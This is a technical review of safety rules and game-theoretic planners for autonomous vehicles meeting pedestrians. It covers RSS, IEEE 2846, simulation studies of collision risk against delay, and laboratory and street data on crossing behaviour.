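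Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car's duty to a pedestrian depends on who has priority. On a typical residential street, the pedestrian has priority, and cars must plan for a standing person to set off in any direction. The person may accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then brake at the same rate, covering 50 centimetres in total, so the car must be able to stay at least that far away. On a road where cars have priority, the car may plan for someone on the pavement to stay there. If the person steps out while the car can still stop, it must brake. If the person steps out too late for the car to stop and it hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS.

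This is much weaker than a guarantee that nobody gets hurt. If the woman at the kerb doesn't have priority, RSS allows the car to approach her at 30 km/h without slowing. If she then steps out when the car is 7 metres away, it may hit her even though it has done everything RSS requires.

Assumptions about hidden pedestrians are harder to settle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't jump into the road. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* considers a child who might run out at 10 km/h from a line of parked cars. It concludes that full worst-case planning would limit the car to less than 1 m/s even 5 metres from the parked cars, and calls this "too defensive".

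That example assumes the child needs 15 metres to stop. With the acceleration, braking and delay that Mobileye uses for the standing pedestrian, the child needs only about 5 metres. A car 5 metres away would then be on the edge of the safe distance, which weakens the argument that the worst case is impractical.

Mobileye instead clears the car of responsibility if it meets two conditions. From the moment the pedestrian becomes visible, the car must not accelerate and must then brake, and its average speed from that same moment until the collision must be lower than the pedestrian's. If the child starts one metre from the car's path, they collide after less than 0.4 seconds, before the car has begun to brake, so the car meets the second condition only if it was already travelling below 10 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues reach a similar figure, and they see a contradiction between this condition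 and Mobileye's complaint about defensive driving. They also point out that RSS mainly serves to exclude responsibility, which is different from showing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Mobileye still lists RSS among its technologies in 2026. In May, its *AV Safety* page reported that the testing organisation TÜV SÜD had certified the company's safety approach for SAE Level 4, at which a car drives itself without human help in defined conditions.

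#### IEEE 2846

RSS is one company's model, while IEEE 2846 is an industry standard for the assumptions that any such model should make. IEEE, the engineering association that publishes it, asks developers to consider behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". According to slides from IEEE (2022), developers must assume a maximum speed, a maximum rate of changing direction and a maximum response time for a person crossing the road. At junctions with hidden road users, they must also consider how quickly those people can speed up and slow down.

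The robustness level ε limits how often people behave unexpectedly, while these assumptions limit how quickly they can move. The assumptions still depend on frequency, though, because under the wording "credible or measurable rate" somebody has to decide how rare a movement must be before a car can ignore it.

The standard names the quantities and leaves developers to choose the numbers. IEEE's slides include pedestrian speeds from earlier studies, and the range is wide. With those speeds, the formula for a person 3 metres from the car's path gives these limits, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s²:

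| Assumed maximum speed of the person | Highest speed at which the car can pass |
|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s, the average at an unsignalised crosswalk | 24 m/s (86 km/h) |
| 2.7 m/s, Mobileye's running child | 9.8 m/s (35 km/h) |
| 4.6 m/s, the fastest jaywalker in one study | 2.4 m/s (9 km/h) |
| 12.4 m/s, the fastest running speed in the slides | none |

A developer could follow the standard with either of these numbers, but the resulting cars would behave very differently outside a school. According to Graubohm and colleagues, the EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles set a pedestrian speed of 5 km/h in collision tests, although young children can run twice as fast.

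The 2022 standard remains active. IEEE (2026) reported in May that an amendment, IEEE 2846a, covers additional scenarios and road users. The approved draft was on sale, and the final version was due that summer. IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, explains step by step how to apply the standard, including how to choose and validate values. Eight companies vote in the working group, including the robotaxi operators Waymo and Zoox, and regulators sometimes attend as observers. This process is less public than the debate Graubohm and colleagues want.

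### When stopping isn't the safest action

Once the car is too close to stop, braking can turn a near miss into a collision. Suppose a car 4.5 metres long is travelling at 13.4 m/s and is 11 metres from the woman's line when she starts walking towards its path at 1.6 m/s from 2 metres away. If the car holds its speed, its rear clears her line after 1.16 seconds, just before she arrives at 1.25 seconds. If it brakes at 8 m/s² after the usual delay, it is still crossing her line at 7.4 m/s when she arrives, and she walks into its side.

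But if she runs at 2.7 m/s, she gets in front of the car before it passes. It then hits her at 13.4 m/s if it holds its speed and at 10.5 m/s if it brakes. Braking still has the better worst case, while holding speed is better if she can be relied on to keep walking. This choice wouldn't arise with a walking pedestrian if the car had slowed to 12 m/s earlier.

A hard stop can also cause a crash behind the car. If two cars are travelling at the same speed *v*, the driver behind needs a gap of at least

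*vρ* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *v*²/(2*B*),

where *ρ* is that driver's response time, *b* is how hard the driver brakes and *B* is how hard the car in front brakes. This is the RSS formula for a safe following distance, without its allowance for the rear car speeding up during the response time. At 13.4 m/s, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 24 metres if the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², but only 13 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s². A driver following 1.5 seconds behind is 20 metres back. That driver hits the car at about 24 km/h in the first case and stops in time in the second. Robotaxi crash records include rear-end collisions of this kind.

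RSS protects the driver behind by setting a maximum braking rate that others can rely on. The car must not exceed this rate, even to avoid somebody else's mistake. This could prevent it from braking as hard as it physically can for a child, when stopping a few metres sooner would be worth a dented bumper. Braking gently and early avoids much of the conflict, because it gives the driver behind more time and leaves the car with less speed to lose if the child steps out.

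A planner should measure the car's stopping distance to a point before the crosswalk. A car that stops on the crosswalk blocks the people it stopped for, and they may have to walk around it into a lane where other drivers can't see them. If the car can't stop in time, clearing the crosswalk may be safer than stopping on it. Graubohm and colleagues note that a pedestrian can run into the side of a stationary car, so no choice of speed prevents every collision.

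### When the assumptions are wrong

The guarantee holds only if the car detects the person and the assumed limits are right. The car that approaches at 9.3 m/s because it can stop in exactly 10 metres will hit the person at 6.6 m/s (24 km/h) if it can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 8, perhaps because the road is wet. If the road is dry but the car detects the person half a second late, it hits them at 8.6 m/s, almost its original speed. If it never detects them, the rule has no effect.

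Bad weather can make the braking error much larger. Graubohm and colleagues note that deceleration in winter can be less than 1 m/s². At 1 m/s², a car at 30 mph needs about 97 metres to stop instead of 18. Cars can drive more slowly in bad weather, but their estimates of the friction of the road ahead are imprecise.

According to IEEE's working group page, errors in perception and prediction are outside the scope of IEEE 2846, and the standard doesn't guarantee a system's overall safety. RSS treats planning separately from sensing. For sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose independent sensor systems that can each detect the same object.

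A proof is useful because a developer would need to drive a car about 30 billion miles to show by testing alone that it causes fewer than one death per billion hours, and would have to repeat the testing after changing the planning software. A proof about braking distances still holds after a software change as long as the new software obeys the same rules. But it can't be used to determine how often people exceed the assumed speed or how often the sensors miss them, which developers can only learn from data. Graubohm and colleagues point out that even the risk from hidden pedestrians can't be calculated without knowing how often people step out in front of cars where each system operates.

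## Collision risk against delay: planners compared in simulation

Researchers run planners against simulated pedestrians to study how often people exceed the speeds assumed in braking rules and how much time a careful car loses, which the rules alone don't show. A useful test must measure both collisions and delay, because a planner could avoid nearly all collisions by always stopping for pedestrians, or all delay by never stopping for them.

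### Reading a trade-off curve

Most planners have a setting that makes the car more or less careful. Running a planner at several settings and plotting collision risk against delay gives a trade-off curve. One planner is better than another only if it is safer at the same delay or causes less delay at the same risk.

The person who steps out 10 metres ahead, from the discussion of stopping distance, gives a simple example. Suppose a car travelling at 13.4 m/s slows at 2 m/s² to a speed *v* before it reaches the danger spot, then speeds up again at the same rate. It loses (13.4 − *v*)²/(2 × 13.4) seconds. If somebody steps out, it brakes at 8 m/s². Here is what happens to a car that takes half a second to react and to one that takes a full second:

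| Speed at the danger spot | Delay | Impact speed, half-second reaction | Impact speed, one-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4 m/s | 0 | 11.3 m/s | 13.4 m/s |
| 11 m/s | 0.2 s | 7.0 m/s | 11 m/s |
| 9.3 m/s | 0.6 s | 0 | 8.7 m/s |
| 8 m/s | 1.1 s | 0 | 5.7 m/s |
| 6.9 m/s | 1.6 s | 0 | 0 |

The quicker car is the better design. With a delay of 0.6 seconds it stops in time, while the slower car hits the person at 8.7 m/s and needs a delay of 1.6 seconds to avoid the collision. But if a researcher tests each car at only one setting, the quicker one at 11 m/s and the slower one at 6.9 m/s, the slower car looks safer and the quicker car looks faster, so the test doesn't show which design is better.

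### Who goes first, and who waits

*Scenario-Optimization-Based Velocity Planning of Autonomous Vehicles for Interacting With Pedestrians* (Jekl, Dabčević and colleagues, 2025) came close to producing such a curve. In its planner, a robust controller supplies a safe acceleration, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) supplies one that gets the car through faster and more smoothly. A supervisor then applies the acceleration closest to the network's that still satisfies the safety constraints.

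To set those constraints, the supervisor draws 1,000 possible accelerations for the pedestrian in the recommended version. It rules out actions that would bring the car and the pedestrian both too close at the same time to the point where their paths cross, with a safety distance of 2 metres. It repeats this every 0.05 seconds, and the calculation usually takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds.

The scene is an unsignalised crosswalk with one car and one pedestrian. The baseline is stochastic model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead using probabilities for what the pedestrian will do. It sent the car first in 38 of 100 scenes. In the new planner, a weight on the pedestrian's walking speed in the training reward determines how often the car goes first. With a weight of −200, the car often goes first. With a weight of 0.7, the pedestrian goes first almost every time and the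 car's average trip takes longer, although the car slows down without stopping.

Jekl and colleagues prefer a weight of −0.3, which they consider the best balance between gentle acceleration and travel time. Because the weight is negative, the training reward goes up when the pedestrian walks more slowly. They report travel time only for the car. A fair trade-off curve would also count the time pedestrians lose waiting at the kerb, because a planner can shorten the car's trip by making more people wait.

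They then tested the planner in the traffic simulator SUMO against a more elaborate pedestrian model, in 100 runs with random starting positions. The car went first in 39 runs with the recommended version, and there were no collisions. Changing the number of sampled accelerations made little difference. Because the measured collision risk was zero throughout, the results show how priority trades against travel time but not how collision risk does. The car also started each run from a standstill, which makes stopping for a pedestrian easier than when it arrives at 30 km/h.

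### A planner that estimates how rational the pedestrian is

In *Social-Aware Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Coupled Decision-Making and Behavior Planning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, Dang (2026) measures both collisions and speed. The planner estimates how many steps of reasoning the pedestrian uses, from none to two, and how rational she is. Rationality is the parameter λ of quantal response equilibrium, which is higher for someone who makes fewer mistakes.

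The planner updates both estimates as it observes the pedestrian. In one run, Dang programmed her to walk out in front of a car 34 metres away and travelling at 9.3 m/s, although the model predicted that she would wait. The planner's estimate of her rationality dropped, and the car slowed to 2 m/s in under five seconds.

For the main test, Dang took 100 scenes from a virtual-reality experiment with human drivers and simulated each one 100 times. Dang does not report the drivers' collision rate.

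| | Human drivers | Dang's planner |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters ending in a collision | – | 0.15% |
| Encounters in which the car yields | 51% | 75% |
| Average speed | 9.47 m/s | 9.60 m/s |
| Average peak acceleration or braking | 2.23 m/s² | 1.87 m/s² |

The planner yielded more often than the drivers and still went slightly faster, possibly because it could yield without stopping. In one of Dang's example runs, the car started slowing 46 metres away, dropped from 9.3 to 6.6 m/s while the pedestrian crossed, and never stopped. As in the table of delays above, a small reduction in speed adds very little delay. However, the human drivers met real people and the planner met a simulated pedestrian, so part of the difference may come from the pedestrians.

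A collision rate of 0.15% is 15 collisions in 10,000 runs. At that rate, a car that met fifty pedestrians a day would hit one about every two weeks. Dang attributes the collisions to randomness in the model, since both players sometimes choose an inferior action and the planner evaluates its options by random sampling. The planner also decides only every 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 9.3 m/s travels more than 7 metres.

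The planner's reward may also play a part. Before weighting, it subtracts about 30 points for a collision at 9.6 m/s and 5 for every 0.8-second step at a standstill, so standing still for six steps, or just under five seconds, is penalized about as much as hitting someone. Dang multiplies each term by a weight, which could change this ratio a great deal. A collision penalty equal to a few seconds of delay is far too low for a real car.

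Dang also varied the planner's starting estimate of the pedestrian's rationality:

| Starting estimate of λ | Collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.76% | 9.26 m/s |
| 10 | 0.15% | 9.60 m/s |
| 100 | 0.08% | 9.94 m/s |

A higher estimate improves both safety and speed, so the simulation results favour 100. Dang sensibly didn't trust the simulation to choose the setting and used 10, reasoning that real pedestrians are less predictable and that a planner too confident in their rationality would adapt too slowly.

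The thesis also covers a shared space outside a railway station in Hamburg, where a car has to get past three pedestrians. Dang trained several planners by reinforcement learning on recorded scenes and tested them on 18 others. The full version estimates the physical danger from each pedestrian and the uncertainty in their next movement.

| | Collisions in 18 scenes | Average speed | Average peak acceleration or braking |
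|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier planner using uncertain forecasts | 3 | 4.14 m/s | 3.74 m/s² |
| Dang's planner without a model of interactions | 4 | 4.31 m/s | 1.56 m/s² |
| Dang's planner with interactions but no risk estimate | 2 | 4.04 m/s | 1.66 m/s² |
| Dang's full planner | 1 | 4.47 m/s | 1.62 m/s² |
| Recorded human drivers | 0 | 2.92 m/s | 4.24 m/s² |

Dang's full planner had the fewest collisions and the highest speed, so on these figures it beats the other three planners. It doesn't beat the human drivers, who were slower but hit nobody. The planner's higher speed saves about six seconds over 50 metres, but it had one collision in 18 scenes. Choosing it over the human drivers would therefore mean accepting one collision to save less than two minutes across all 18 scenes.

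### Equilibrium planners without collision figures

The planners that come closest to the theory in the earlier sections have weaker tests. Rafee Musabbir's doctoral thesis at the University of California, Davis, *Autonomous Vehicle Interaction with Pedestrians in Urban Environment* (2023), computes an approximate Nash equilibrium for a car and up to five pedestrians at a crosswalk. A second version adds an adversary that tries to raise each player's costs, much as in the robust games of Velasevic and colleagues. Under a growing disturbance to everyone's movements, the paths wobbled in the first version but stayed smooth in the second.

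To check the games against reality, observers with stopwatches timed pedestrians at two crossings in Davis, and Rafee Musabbir compared the averages with 20 simulated runs per scene. In the smallest scene, people took 10.33 seconds on average, compared with 10.25 in the ordinary game and 10.37 in the robust game. Across all five scenes, the errors were at most 0.41 seconds for the ordinary game and 0.62 for the robust one. The times match partly because Musabbir scaled up the simulated times for larger groups by a factor taken from the same stopwatch data.

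In all five scenes, simulated pedestrians took 0.06 to 0.46 seconds longer to cross in the robust game. Robustness might be the reason, but the two games also had different kinds of noise. The thesis doesn't compare collisions or the car's delay, so its results don't show whether the adversary makes the crossing safer.

In *Multiple-vehicle Trajectory Planning Framework Considering Vulnerable Road Users*, a report for the US Center for Pedestrian and Bicyclist Safety, Shen, Shi and Qin (2024) avoid computing a Nash equilibrium because it is hard to do in real time. Each automated car on a two-lane road tries out possible accelerations and steering angles and picks the combination that scores best over the next eight steps, assuming that everyone else keeps their current speed and direction. If each step lasts 0.2 seconds, as in the rest of the simulation, the car plans 1.6 seconds ahead.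 At the target speed of 13 m/s, it travels about 21 metres in that time, which is also the distance it needs to stop at 4 m/s², not counting any delay before braking.

Shen and colleagues ran one simulation with many cars and one with many pedestrians. In the first, a car drove past a waiting pedestrian without slowing, and a later car slowed once the pedestrian had set off. In the second, cars braked for groups and moved on when the crosswalk was clear. They conclude that the method balances safety and efficiency, but they report no collision rate or delay and do not compare the method with another planner. They also adjusted the parameters by hand until the simulated behaviour looked right. The two runs show little more than that the program produces plausible traffic.

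Other comparisons focus on computing time. In *Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory* (2025), a Nash planner needed about 1 second for a scene with a pedestrian and a human-driven car, while two rival methods needed 46 and 178 seconds. With five road users it needed 3 seconds, which the paper counts as real time because the scene lasts about 5 seconds. A car that starts 25 metres from the woman at the kerb at 30 km/h would also reach her in 3 seconds.

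Panahandeh's thesis, *Graph-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory* (2024), compares planners over ten runs of an intersection scene. It also covers Stackelberg planners, in which one player commits to an action and the other responds, and Bayesian planners. Panahandeh tried both kinds of planner with a pedestrian and a real autonomous bus on the University of Waterloo campus.

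None of these studies ran a Nash planner, a worst-case planner and an intermediate one at the same crossing. The closest is the crossing game of Lanzetti and colleagues, which compares them by calculation, using invented payoffs. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two game-theoretic controllers on small physical vehicles at an intersection, without pedestrians. When both vehicles played the same Nash strategy, they could both yield and halt indefinitely, the same gridlock as in the payoff table. Stackelberg controllers avoided this when the vehicles agreed on who led. Otherwise, both could lead and collide, or both could follow and wait.

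### How many runs are enough?

If a planner has a collision rate of 3%, there is about a 5% chance that 100 runs will produce no collisions. The absence of collisions in Jekl and colleagues' runs therefore doesn't rule out a rate just below 3%. At that rate, a car that met fifty pedestrians a day would hit more than one of them a day on average. In general, if *n* runs produce no collisions, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

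Comparing two planners takes many more runs. Suppose one planner collides half as often as another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher needs roughly this many runs of each:

| Collision rate of the riskier planner | Runs needed per planner |
|---|---|
| 1 in 18 | 800 |
| 0.15% | 31,000 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million |

Dang's 18 shared-space scenes are far too few to compare the collision rates of the full planner and the earlier one. If both had a true rate of 2 in 18, their counts would differ by two or more about 40% of the time. The single-pedestrian results are firmer. Assuming 10,000 runs for each setting, the gap between 276 collisions and 15 can't be due to chance, although the gap between 15 and 8 could be.

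Even 47 million runs are feasible. If each takes about five seconds to compute, roughly the time Dang's planner takes on an ordinary processor, one computer would need seven years and a thousand computers three days.

Researchers can also count near misses, which are more frequent than collisions. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) measures post-encroachment time, the gap between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. It treats a gap below 1.5 seconds as critical and braking harder than 2.5 m/s² as abrupt. These measures need fewer simulation runs, but a planner with fewer near misses may not have fewer collisions. Near misses also don't measure severity, since a car that passes close to people at 10 km/h could have many short gaps and do little harm.

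### The simulated pedestrian decides the result

Running more simulations doesn't help if the pedestrian model is wrong. Suppose that in the crossing game, a car always maintains its speed and a simulated family always plays its best response, which is to wait. After a million runs, the car has had no collisions and no delay. But if one real family in twenty is careless and steps out, the same car has five full-speed collisions per hundred encounters. The simulation can't reveal these collisions because the simulated family follows the same theory that the car relies on.

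The published tests have milder versions of this problem. Jekl and colleagues fitted their elaborate pedestrian model to drone recordings of a crossing in Germany. The model reproduced who went first in every recorded encounter, and its simulated positions were off by 16 centimetres on average. But because there were few recordings, they validated the model on the same encounters they had used to fit it, varying only the starting times. They then used the model both to supply the accelerations that the supervisor guards against and to simulate the pedestrian in the test. The supervisor was therefore tested on the kind of behaviour it was designed to handle. If a child sprinted in a way that the model never generates, that behaviour would be missing from both the supervisor's design and the test.

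In Dang's single-pedestrian test, the simulated pedestrian follows the same type of model that the planner uses to predict her. That may be why the car was both safer and faster when the planner relied on her acting rationally. Shen and colleagues move their pedestrians with an optimiser similar to the cars', plus some random noise.

A planner's simulation results can depend on how the pedestrian is modelled. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) presents a pedestrian for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. This pedestrian sees only some of the nearby vehicles, misjudges their distance, revises its decision every 0.3 seconds and needs about a third of a second to start moving. It can stop, walk, run or step back, and it learned when to do each through reinforcement learning. In the paper's comparison, it reproduces ten crossing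 behaviours documented in real people, while CARLA's default pedestrian reproduces three. The default lacks impatience, the tendency to accept smaller gaps after a longer wait, so tests that use only the default pedestrian don't cover this behaviour.

Wang, Dogar and colleagues tested two car controllers against two pedestrian models at a simulated zebra crossing, with the car approaching at 30 km/h. One was CARLA's default pedestrian, which walks to its destination with simple avoidance and doesn't predict what vehicles will do. The other was a model of human perception and decision-making that can represent different individuals. The human-like pedestrian chose gaps more realistically, and the cars braked more smoothly when they encountered it.

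They also searched for dangerous cases. For each of 100 simulated individuals, a search program tried 60 starting times to find the one that produced the shortest gap between car and pedestrian. This finds dangerous cases much faster than random runs, but the results do not show how often such cases occur. Unsafe encounters arose only for some individuals at some starting times, so a test with a single average pedestrian could miss them.

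Wang, Dogar and colleagues used the dangerous cases to tune the distance at which the car starts an emergency stop. A shorter distance saves time but adds risk, so each value is a point on the trade-off curve. They used human-like pedestrians because a controller tuned against exaggerated ones, such as the "suicidal" pedestrian who tries to get hit, may become too cautious around everyone else. A controller tuned against pedestrians who always behave sensibly would not be cautious enough.

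## Do people cross as the equilibrium predicts? Laboratory tests and recorded traffic

Simulating pedestrians requires evidence about real ones, which researchers collect in laboratories and at real crossings. In a laboratory they can set the car's speed and distance and repeat the same encounter many times, but they have to remove the danger. Real crossings are dangerous, but researchers there see only what people do and have to guess whether somebody at the kerb wanted to cross at all. The results also seem to disagree about Nash equilibrium. Researchers concluded from a 2023 experiment that drivers and pedestrians don't play it, while in a 2026 experiment a model derived from it described pedestrians well.

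### Thirty-two pairs in linked simulators

Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium*, linked two simulators at the University of Leeds so that a driver and a pedestrian in separate rooms could meet on the same virtual street. The driver sat in a Jaguar on a moving platform inside a dome. The pedestrian walked in a nine-by-four-metre room, with the street projected on its floor and walls, and appeared to the driver as a set of pink spheres.

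Thirty-two pairs took part in 40 crossings each. Half were at a zebra crossing, where British rules give the pedestrian priority, and half were at an unmarked place where the researchers assumed that the driver had priority. The pedestrian stood behind a bus stop, heard a tone and stepped to the kerb. At that moment the car was three to seven seconds away. The researchers told both participants to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but also wanted to stay safe.

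At 30 mph, a car three seconds away is 40 metres from the crossing. Braking gently to a stop at 4 m/s² takes about 22.5 metres, which leaves the driver about 1.3 seconds to react. An attentive driver could therefore give way whenever the car was at least three seconds away. The lane was 4.55 metres wide and took about 3.5 seconds to walk across, and most pedestrians set off within a second or two. A car six or seven seconds away hardly had to slow, so drivers and pedestrians mainly competed for the crossing when the car was closer.

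At the zebra crossing, the 32 pedestrians differed only when the car was two or three seconds away. At longer times they all went first, and nine went first in every trial. (The paper describes the trials as starting at three seconds, but its results include some at two.) At the unmarked place, very few went first at the shortest times, and more did as the time increased. Three people never went first there, and three others went first at rates that rose and fell as the car's time to arrival increased. A planner that assumed an average pedestrian would be wrong about many of these people.

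### Five models of the same crossings

Kalantari and colleagues tried to reproduce these choices with five models. The simplest is a logit model, which doesn't use game theory. It adds a constant for the type of crossing, a weight times the car's time to arrival and a weight times the pedestrian's waiting time, then converts the total *U* into the probability that the pedestrian crosses first, 1/(1 + exp(−*U*)). The model accounts for a car slowing down, because that increases its time to arrival, but not for what the pedestrian expects the driver to do next.

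The other four are games in which each side passes or waits. Two use payoffs from a 2019 paper by Wu and colleagues, which combine the time a player loses by waiting with a risk equal to one divided by the car's time to arrival. For the other two, Kalantari and colleagues revised these payoffs. In the revised version, a player without priority feels more risk when going first, a player who gives way also loses the time the other takes to cross, and both lose extra time if both wait.

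They then solved each set of payoffs in two ways. One was the formula for the mixed Nash equilibrium. The other was the dual accumulator, a model of deliberation that Golman, Bhatia and Kane published in 2020. Both players start with no preference. At each step, a player works out what passing and waiting would be worth against the other's current probabilities, and moves its estimate *V* of each action part of the way towards that figure:

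*V*(new) = (1 − ω) × *V*(old) + ω × expected payoff.

The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(λ*V*), and the steps repeat until the probabilities change by less than 0.001. In the original model, players draw random samples of each other's actions, which Kalantari and colleagues replaced with an average.

When the process settles, *V* equals the expected payoff, so the players are in a quantal response equilibrium. If there are several such equilibria, the accumulator determines which one the players reach. Researchers can also compare the number of steps it takes with the time people take to decide.

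The table shows each model's root mean squared error, the typical distance between predicted and observed crossing rates on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures come from Kalantari's doctoral thesis, *Modelling vehicle-pedestrian interactions at unsignalised locations employing game-theoretic models* (2023), which reprints the study.

| Model | Error, zebra | Error, unmarked | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
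| Logit | 0.150 | 0.195 | 128 |
| Original payoffs, Nash | 0.262 | 0.339 | 96 |
| Original payoffs, accumulator | 0.209 | 0.290 | 99 |
| Revised payoffs, Nash | 0.237 | 0.568 | 160 |
| Revised payoffs, accumulator | 0.088 | 0.139 | 162 |

The article reports that the best model cut the baseline's error by 70% at the zebra crossing and 67% at the unmarked one. The baseline used the original payoffs with the Nash formula. The reductions calculated from the figures in the thesis are 66% and 59%, but the best model is the same in both sources.

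Against the logit model, which is a harder test than the baseline, the falls are 41% and 29%. The best model also has 162 fitted parameters for 1,280 decisions, or one for about every eight decisions. The Bayesian information criterion penalizes a model for each fitted parameter, and lower scores are better. On this measure the best game scores 1,541, nearly the same as the 1,544 of the logit model, which includes no strategic reasoning.

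Kalantari and colleagues also checked whether the accumulator takes more steps when people take longer to set off. Over 823 crossings, the correlation was weak but reliably above zero, at 0.21. In one unmarked trial with the car four seconds away, the accumulator fluctuated for a long time and then predicted that the pedestrian would wait, but he crossed.

### Why the Nash formulas did badly

The original payoffs leave out priority, so the first Nash formula gives the same prediction for a zebra crossing as for an unmarked one. In its simplest form, the pedestrian goes first with probability *at*²/(1 + *at*²), where *t* is the car's time to arrival and *a* is the weight on lost time. With *a* = 0.1, that is 47% at three seconds and 83% at seven. The probability rises with time to arrival, as it should, but Kalantari and colleagues fitted each pair's trials at both kinds of crossing together.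 A pedestrian who always went first at the zebra crossing and seldom at the unmarked one would therefore get a single curve somewhere in between.

The revised payoffs include priority, yet with the Nash formula they produced an error of 0.57 at the unmarked crossing. Predicting 50% every time could never be off by more than 0.5. The error arises because, as in the game with the father and daughter, the pedestrian in a mixed equilibrium crosses just often enough to leave the driver indifferent between passing and yielding. If the driver has priority, passing is more attractive, so the pedestrian has to cross more often to offset it.

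Here is what the formula gives for one set of values inside the ranges that Kalantari and colleagues allowed (*a* = 0.3, an extra delay factor of 1.8 when both go, 1.2 for the other two multipliers, and 3.5 seconds to cross):

| Car's time to arrival | Crosses first, zebra | Crosses first, unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 96% | 100% |
| 5 seconds | 89% | 91% |
| 7 seconds | 85% | 86% |

The formula predicts that pedestrians cross less often when the car is further away, and slightly more often where they don't have priority. Real pedestrians did the opposite in both cases. Using other values in the formula doesn't correct the prediction about priority, because whenever it gives a valid probability at the zebra crossing, it gives one at least as high at the unmarked place.

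A deeper problem is that these percentages are mostly not equilibria. With the same values, if the car is at least four seconds away, a pedestrian at the zebra crossing does better by crossing than by waiting, whatever the driver does. The game then has a single Nash equilibrium, in which the pedestrian crosses and the driver yields, and neither randomises. At three seconds, each side's best action depends on the other's, and there are several equilibria. This agrees well with behaviour at the zebra crossing, where people differed at the shortest times and all went first at the longer ones.

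With the same values, crossing is the only equilibrium at the unmarked place from four seconds upwards. That can't describe the three people who never went first, unless their payoffs were quite different. Still, the article's title goes further than the experiment, which tested a formula for the equilibrium in which both sides randomise. With payoffs like these, neither side usually has a reason to randomise.

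The accumulator doesn't have this restriction. With a high λ, it can settle near the pure equilibrium in which the pedestrian goes and the driver yields. Some of its advantage may therefore come from reaching a Nash equilibrium that the formula ruled out. Kalantari and colleagues doubt that other payoffs would rescue the mixed-strategy formula, because it uses only the opponent's payoffs. That is a good reason not to use it to predict pedestrians, but it is little evidence about the pure equilibria.

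### The same models on a real street

For the thesis, Kalantari recorded traffic at two marked crossings in Leeds for a week each in May 2022. One was an ordinary zebra crossing and the other a staggered one, which people cross one lane at a time with a refuge in the middle. Sensors on lamp posts tracked everyone's position and speed. The sensor data gave 813 cases in which a car and a pedestrian reached the crossing within seven seconds of each other. Kalantari watched the video clips and kept 562.

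In 131 cases, most of those he discarded, the car went first and the pedestrian had not turned towards the crossing, so he judged that the two were not interacting. The pedestrian went first in 429 of the cases he kept, or 76%. If all 131 pedestrians had in fact been waiting for the car to pass, the share would be 62%. The recordings can't show whether they wanted to cross, whereas in the simulator the researchers knew that everyone did.

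The five models had similar errors on these recordings. The accumulator with the original payoffs had the lowest, 0.300, compared with 0.310 for the original Nash formula and 0.314 for the logit model. The revised Nash formula was again last, at 0.356. All five did better than always predicting 76%, which would give an error of about 0.43, but the recordings give little reason to prefer any of the first three models over the others.

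Kalantari suggests that the gaps closed because each model described the average person, whereas in the simulator it had described each pair separately. Another likely reason is that the street had only marked crossings. One curve in the original Nash formula no longer had to fit two kinds of crossing, and a rising curve was enough.

He then used the parameters fitted to the 32 pairs in the simulator to predict behaviour on the street, but none of the models predicted it well. Several differences between the two settings could explain this. People on the street rarely waited more than five seconds, while waiting time had mattered a great deal in the simulator. Drivers who gave way lost an average of 2.6 seconds on the street and 4.5 in the simulator, where the researchers had told drivers and pedestrians to hurry. The pedestrians in the simulator were also all aged 19 to 34.

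The form of a model may carry over from the laboratory, but its numerical values did not hold even at another crossing in the same city. This is a serious problem for anyone who tests planners against simulated pedestrians.

### Crosswalks in Indiana and Beijing

Zhang and Fricker (2022), in *Smart Interaction*, fitted a quantal response equilibrium to recorded traffic. In spring 2017 they filmed two crosswalks on the campus of Purdue University in Indiana, both across one-way streets with a 25 mph limit and signs telling drivers to yield. They counted an interaction when a pedestrian came to the kerb intending to cross and a driver noticed and either yielded or drove on. Observers had to judge the intention and the noticing from video. They counted 170 interactions in 40 minutes at one crosswalk and 1,437 in 160 minutes at the other.

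They chose quantal response because pure Nash equilibrium leaves out things that people do. Their example is a Norwegian study of cyclists at crosswalks. In one equilibrium the cyclist rides across and the driver yields, and in the other the cyclist yields and the driver goes. Some cyclists instead got off and walked across in front of a yielding driver. That outcome isn't an equilibrium, but it makes sense for a cyclist who can't tell whether the driver is aggressive. Fricker and Zhang had often observed the same outcome at crosswalks in an earlier study.

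In Zhang and Fricker's model, each side's payoffs depend on the risk of a conflict and the time saved, and the fitted equilibrium gives a probability that both go. They propose using this probability as a real-time warning for automated vehicles. A planner could use it more easily than a judgment about whether people are rational, because the break-even formulas require it.

Two features of quantal response limit what a good fit can show. Nash play is the limiting case as λ grows, so with the same payoffs and enough freedom in λ, quantal response will fit the data used to estimate it about as well as Nash play or better. The equilibrium also depends only on λ multiplied by the payoffs, so a pedestrian who cares half as much about both crashes and delay but chooses twice as precisely behaves the same way. The recordings can therefore show how people trade conflict risk against time, but not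 how much they care about a crash in absolute terms.

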